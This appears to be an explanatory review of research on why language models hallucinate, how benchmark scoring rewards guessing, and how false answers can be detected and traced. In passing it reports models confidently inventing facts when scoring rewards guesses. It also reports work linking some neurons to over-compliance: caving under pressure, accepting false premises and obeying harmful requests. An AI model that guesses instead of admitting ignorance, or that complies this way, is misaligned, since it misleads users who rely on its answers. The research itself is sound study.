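Later training can change this. If a developer teaches the second birthday model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing about the 200 strangers, it makes no errors. Its δ rises to 0.2, the same as for the repeating model, because it would accept everything it writes but only 80% of real text. It now predicts obituaries less well, but it hasn't fitted any accidents of the training data, so a model can avoid invention without overfitting.

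For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They give a simple example of a system that never hallucinates, a database of questions and answers with a calculator that returns "I don't know" for everything else. A real model has a harder task because it must work out which facts it lacks. Wang and colleagues found that this is difficult when a strong regularity makes the model confident about unfamiliar people.

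On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and that this calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, in which later training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. They note, however, that the multiple-choice test measured a different kind of calibration from the one in their theory. A loss of calibration can be useful if the model is declining to guess, but it is harmful if the model has become too sure of its guesses.

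If pretraining had overfit GPT-4 to the exceptions to its rules, as in the linear model whose confidence rose from 80% to 99%, GPT-4 should have been overconfident before reinforcement learning, but it wasn't on these exam questions. This is only one model from 2023, and exam questions may be a poor guide to obscure facts.

### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that even if models can learn to say "I don't know", the way developers score them discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. Developers who choose between models by their scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

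A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than nothing only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With penalties of three and nine points, the thresholds are 75% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, which uses a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, an unhelpful reply may get a 3 or a 4, while a fair one that contains hallucinations gets a 5 or a 6.

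They also tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They asked the questions once in the usual way and once with a note that only right answers earned credit, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Usual | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
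| GPT-5-mini | Usual | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Under the usual instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The two rows for GPT-5-mini show results from the same weights, so any overfitting is the same in both, but changing the instructions raised the share of wrong answers from 21% to 77%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong.

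This is strong evidence that how readily a model guesses has a large effect on how often it hallucinates. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks are the reason models guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not train two versions of a model under different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on this test than o4-mini, so lower accuracy doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a model that guesses less.

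Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline to answer. They concede that ordinary users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be. Some developers have begun to penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

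### Hallucination rates in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it replied "I don't know". These percentages follow from the scores they report, and rounding may put them off by a point or so:

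| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

All four models date from 2025 and have since had successors. The researchers, three of whom were current or former OpenAI employees out of four, used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between companies. The questions are also obscure (one is about the years in which Santa Anna was vice president), so the figures are weak evidence of how often people encounter false answers in everyday use.

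The researchers also asked the questions with a note that "I don't know" would earn half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The difference between the percentages of right and wrong answers improved for all four models, rising from 5 to 18 points for GPT-5. But the models were still overconfident. When the credit was set at 75% or 90%, equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, every model would have scored better by never answering.

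The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and about a third from Claude. It works best on the guesses the birthday theorem describes, because two random guesses at a date agree only once in 365 attempts. The model had given most of the remaining wrong answers twice, which random guessing among many equally likely answers can't easily explain. The model may have learned a falsehood from its training text, relied on a regularity such as a surname, or become too sure of one arbitrary answer through overfitting.

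## How can one tell what caused a particular false answer?

When a model repeats a wrong answer, its words don't reveal where the error came from. Take the claim that Dimitar Velkov, the chemist from Plovdiv, was born in Russia. A model could arrive at it in at least four ways:

- It fitted an accident of its training sample. For instance, it may have read about only three chemists named Dimitar, who all happened to be Russian.
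- It applied the surname rule, which is a real regularity.
- It had stored Velkov's birthplace, but a more familiar pattern overrode the fact.
- It had nothing to go on and guessed.

Five tests can help to narrow this down, because each cause predicts different results:

| Test | Accident of the sample | Surname rule | Familiar pattern over a stored fact | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again many times | Mostly "Russia" | Mostly "Russia" | Mostly "Russia" | Varied answers |
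| Retrain on different data | Answer changes | "Russia" again | "Russia" again | Answer may change |
| Ask about Plovdiv in isolation | No sign of the fact | No sign of the fact | Model confirms it | No sign of the fact |
| Search the training data | Link to Russia rests on a few people and fails elsewhere | Link is common and holds elsewhere | Birthplace is there, but the pattern is more common | Birthplace is missing or rare |
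| Inspect internal activity | Answer depends on "Dimitar" and "chemist" | Answer depends on "Velkov" | Signs of both answers | Answer depends little on the name |

Real results will be harder to interpret because causes can combine. Overfitting can raise a model's confidence in the surname rule from 80% to 99%. It can also give a model high confidence in one arbitrary guess, which the model will then repeat.

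### Asking the question again

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random draws that pick each word. For example, a model asked what the drug Sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

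Their program samples ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

This simpler version is for models whose probabilities aren't available. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about Velkov's birthplace, of which four mean Russia, three Serbia, two Ukraine and one Bulgaria. Then

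H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

H is 0.50 if eight answers mean Russia and two mean Serbia, and zero if all ten mean Russia. A program that treated every wording as a different answer would get ln 10, or 2.30, in all three cases.

The program can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. It could make the same mistake with "Plovdiv" and "Bulgaria", since being born in Plovdiv implies being born in Bulgaria but not the reverse.

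Farquhar's group tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. The models, which are now outdated, had 7 to 70 billion weights. The method's average AUROC was 0.790 (guessing scores 0.5). Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer is true scored 0.698, and a classifier that predicts errors from the network's internal activity scored 0.687.

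The researchers inferred that arbitrary answers are a main kind of error, because their method, semantic entropy, beat a classifier that could also detect other kinds. But that classifier may have been weak, and newer ones have beaten semantic entropy. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the best classifiers scored 0.90 and 0.93 on long answers from two Llama models, compared with 0.71 and 0.68 for semantic entropy. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals. Its best run scored 0.825 on its own benchmark, where semantic entropy alone scored 0.595.

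A detector that caught every false answer would be very useful, but it wouldn't necessarily show which answers were guesses and which the model had learned. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes a similar point about semantic entropy, which shows that a model is uncertain but not why.

### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for ten identical true answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

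Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's top answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, so the results for classifiers trained on internal activity are more informative. These classifiers also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75–0.86, compared with 0.86–0.96 on the others.

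In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between repeated answers became much less common as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The errors that remain in larger models may therefore be harder to catch by asking the same question again.

A model can also repeat an answer without being nearly certain of it. If it gives Russia a probability of 80%, it will answer "Russia" ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Tan's group sampled at a temperature of 0.5, a common setting that squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If there are only two possible answers, this turns 80% and 20% into 94% and 6%. The model will then answer "Russia" 15 times in a row about 40% of the time. The surname rule could therefore produce a self-consistent error without any overfitting.

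### Retraining, or comparing models

Asking the model the same question again shows only how much its answers vary with the weights fixed. Retraining it on different data shows whether the answer depends on the particular training set. If the answer "Russia" disappears even though the new data contain just as many Russians with surnames like Velkov's, the surname rule becomes a less likely explanation.

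Asking models from several developers the same question is a substitute that takes much less work. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's internal activity to their classifiers raised the scores on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93.

Other studies found much more agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models both answered wrongly by guessing at random, they would pick the same option a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially more often, especially the more accurate ones. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in code written in the programming language Rust, 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the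 other invented items. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote four-option questions that had no real answer and picked a "correct" option for each. Other models tended to choose the same option.

The type of question explains some of the difference, since multiple choice leaves few ways to be wrong. But whatever the type of question, agreement between models is weak evidence of a real regularity. Developers use much of the same web text, so several models may have been trained on the same misprint or on text about the same three chemists. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because models from different developers differ in design and later training as well as in data.

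### Asking for the fact by itself

If a model answers that Velkov was born in Russia, a researcher can open a new conversation and ask whether he was born in Plovdiv. If the model answers "yes" for Plovdiv but "no" for Varna and other cities, that suggests it has stored the fact. Hu and colleagues used separate yes-or-no questions like these to check which facts models had stored about the scientists in TrapQA.

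*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead rewords the question. It distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from errors that recur in every wording. It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", the word that Farquhar's group uses for answers that vary. If some wording produces the right answer, the paper counts the knowledge as accessible. That is reasonable for a fact the model is unlikely to get right by chance, but trying many wordings can produce a right answer by luck. If a model has no information about Velkov but a 10% chance of answering Bulgaria each time, it has an 88% chance of being right at least once in 20 independent attempts.

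Recall failures seem common in leading models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its test but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting the models think before answering reduced this to 11–12%. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. These figures depend on which facts the test included, and the share of encoded facts is probably lower for obscure people.

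### Searching the training data

Searching the training text can show whether it included Velkov's birthplace, or whether a document gave it wrongly. The OLMo models' training text is public, and *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that matches passages in their answers against all 3.2 billion training documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens.

Finding a matching passage in the training data doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and a search for exact phrases can miss a fact that the text states in other words. To tell a chance link from a real regularity, a researcher who counts associations in the training data, as Sun and colleagues did in OLMo's corpus, also needs to count them in text that the model hasn't read.

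### Whether the answer depends on the name

Researchers can also interfere with a network as it answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B a set of 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention to the name and measured how much the models' predictions changed.

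They called a false answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For example, saying that Obama was born in Chicago, a city the model strongly connects with him, is an associated error, while saying that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is an unassociated one. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must also have fallen below that average.

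By this measure, 16% of LLaMA's false answers were associated. Detectors scored 0.86–0.93 on the unassociated errors but only 0.48–0.69 on the associated ones. They failed in much the same way on strong surname correlations in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Internal activity was also similar for associated errors and correct answers. Cheang's group concludes that this activity mainly reflects whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether the answer is true.

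*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that internal signals separate correct from failed recall before the model answers. Both findings could be true if most failures in its tests were of the unassociated kind.

Blocking attention to the name is an intervention, so it can show that an answer depended on the name. For Velkov, such dependence would be evidence against a pure guess. But the answer could still come from the surname rule, a chance link with "Dimitar" or a memorised misprint. Blocking the first name and the surname separately would help distinguish the surname rule from the chance link.

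### Known names and the default refusal

A model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, decline. They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affect one another.

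When the researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting it as a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations. If a user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

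To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. This is evidence of causation because changing the features changed the answer.

The same mechanism can produce a false answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A model that has often read Velkov's name but never his birthplace might invent one for the same reason.

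Lindsey's group acknowledges that activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and that the interventions had to be much stronger than normal activity. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for this kind of research, reported that asking a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features even though it knew the answer, so these features don't simply measure knowledge.

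The circuit explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it outputs "Russia" instead of "Serbia". It also does not show whether the model overfitted, since a network could recognise a name without having fitted any noise.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts false answers. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the false answers from the correct ones, based on how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the answer. A penalty kept the number of neurons the classifier used as low as possible, and it used fewer than one in 1,000.

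On new trivia questions, the classifiers were 70–84% accurate at identifying false answers across six models, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, accuracy was 97% for Llama-3.3-70B but only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

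These results are correlations, so Gao's group tested for cause by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and obey harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance, and suggest that a model invents facts partly because it tends to give people what they ask for. But these experiments measured compliance, so they don't show that the neurons cause a model to give false birthplaces.

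To find out when the neurons arise, the researchers applied the same classifiers to the base models, which had only been pretrained. The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance, and later training had changed the selected neurons' weights relatively little. The signal was evidently present by the end of pretraining. That doesn't show that overfitting produced it, because pretraining is also when a model learns real regularities and when gaps in its knowledge appear.

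*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with two small models. Detection worked again. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROCs were 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on general web questions. But 19 of that model's 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier hadn't selected, and resampling the data often changed which neurons were selected. These neurons are therefore useful indicators of hallucination but not its unique location.

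Silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points on trivia for Gemma and 0.9 points on biomedical questions for the other model. Removing a cause of false answers would be expected to raise accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron the classifier used, including any that indicated a true answer, whereas Gao's group kept only those that indicated a false one.

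### How each cause should respond to a remedy

Training a model differently can also provide evidence about the cause. In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect or something close to it, and "expected" means the effect would follow from the proposed cause.

| Remedy | Accident of the sample | Surname rule | Familiar pattern over a stored fact | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less repetition | Helps (tested on loss) | Reduces excess confidence at most (expected) | Helps if the pattern becomes less common (tested) | May make it worse (tested by repeating more) |
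| Stronger regularisation | Helps (tested on loss) | Reduces excess confidence at most (expected) | Makes it worse (tested) | Doesn't supply the fact (expected) |
| More varied data | Helps (expected) | Helps only if it weakens the rule (tested on photographs) | Helps if it includes enough exceptions (expected) | Helps only if it states the fact (expected) |
| Greater scale | Depends on data per weight (tested on loss) | No help up to 1 billion weights (tested) | Mixed results (tested) | Reduces errors that vary (tested) |
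| Scoring that rewards abstention | Little help if the model is confident (expected) | Little help if the model is confident (expected) | Little help if the model is confident (expected) | Helps (tested through instructions) |

Training for fewer epochs, stopping early or removing duplicates can reduce repetition. The experiments on repetition and weight decay mostly measured average loss, not invented facts. The evidence on guesses comes from Miao and Kearns, who reduced invention by repeating some examples more often.

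Experiments support two of the entries on regularisation. Weight decay reduced overfitting in language models trained on little data, but it increased overshadowing. So if a false answer becomes more frequent under stronger weight decay, overfitting is a less likely cause.

A model's size may affect the causes of its errors as well as their number. In the Gemma 3 family, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that as models got larger, a greater share of errors came from failing to recall encoded facts rather than never having encoded them. Giving a model time to think may help more with these recall failures than adding facts to its training data.

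Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models scored better when the instructions gave partial credit for "I don't know". Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% for associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so using refusal training to remove guesses may also remove some true answers.
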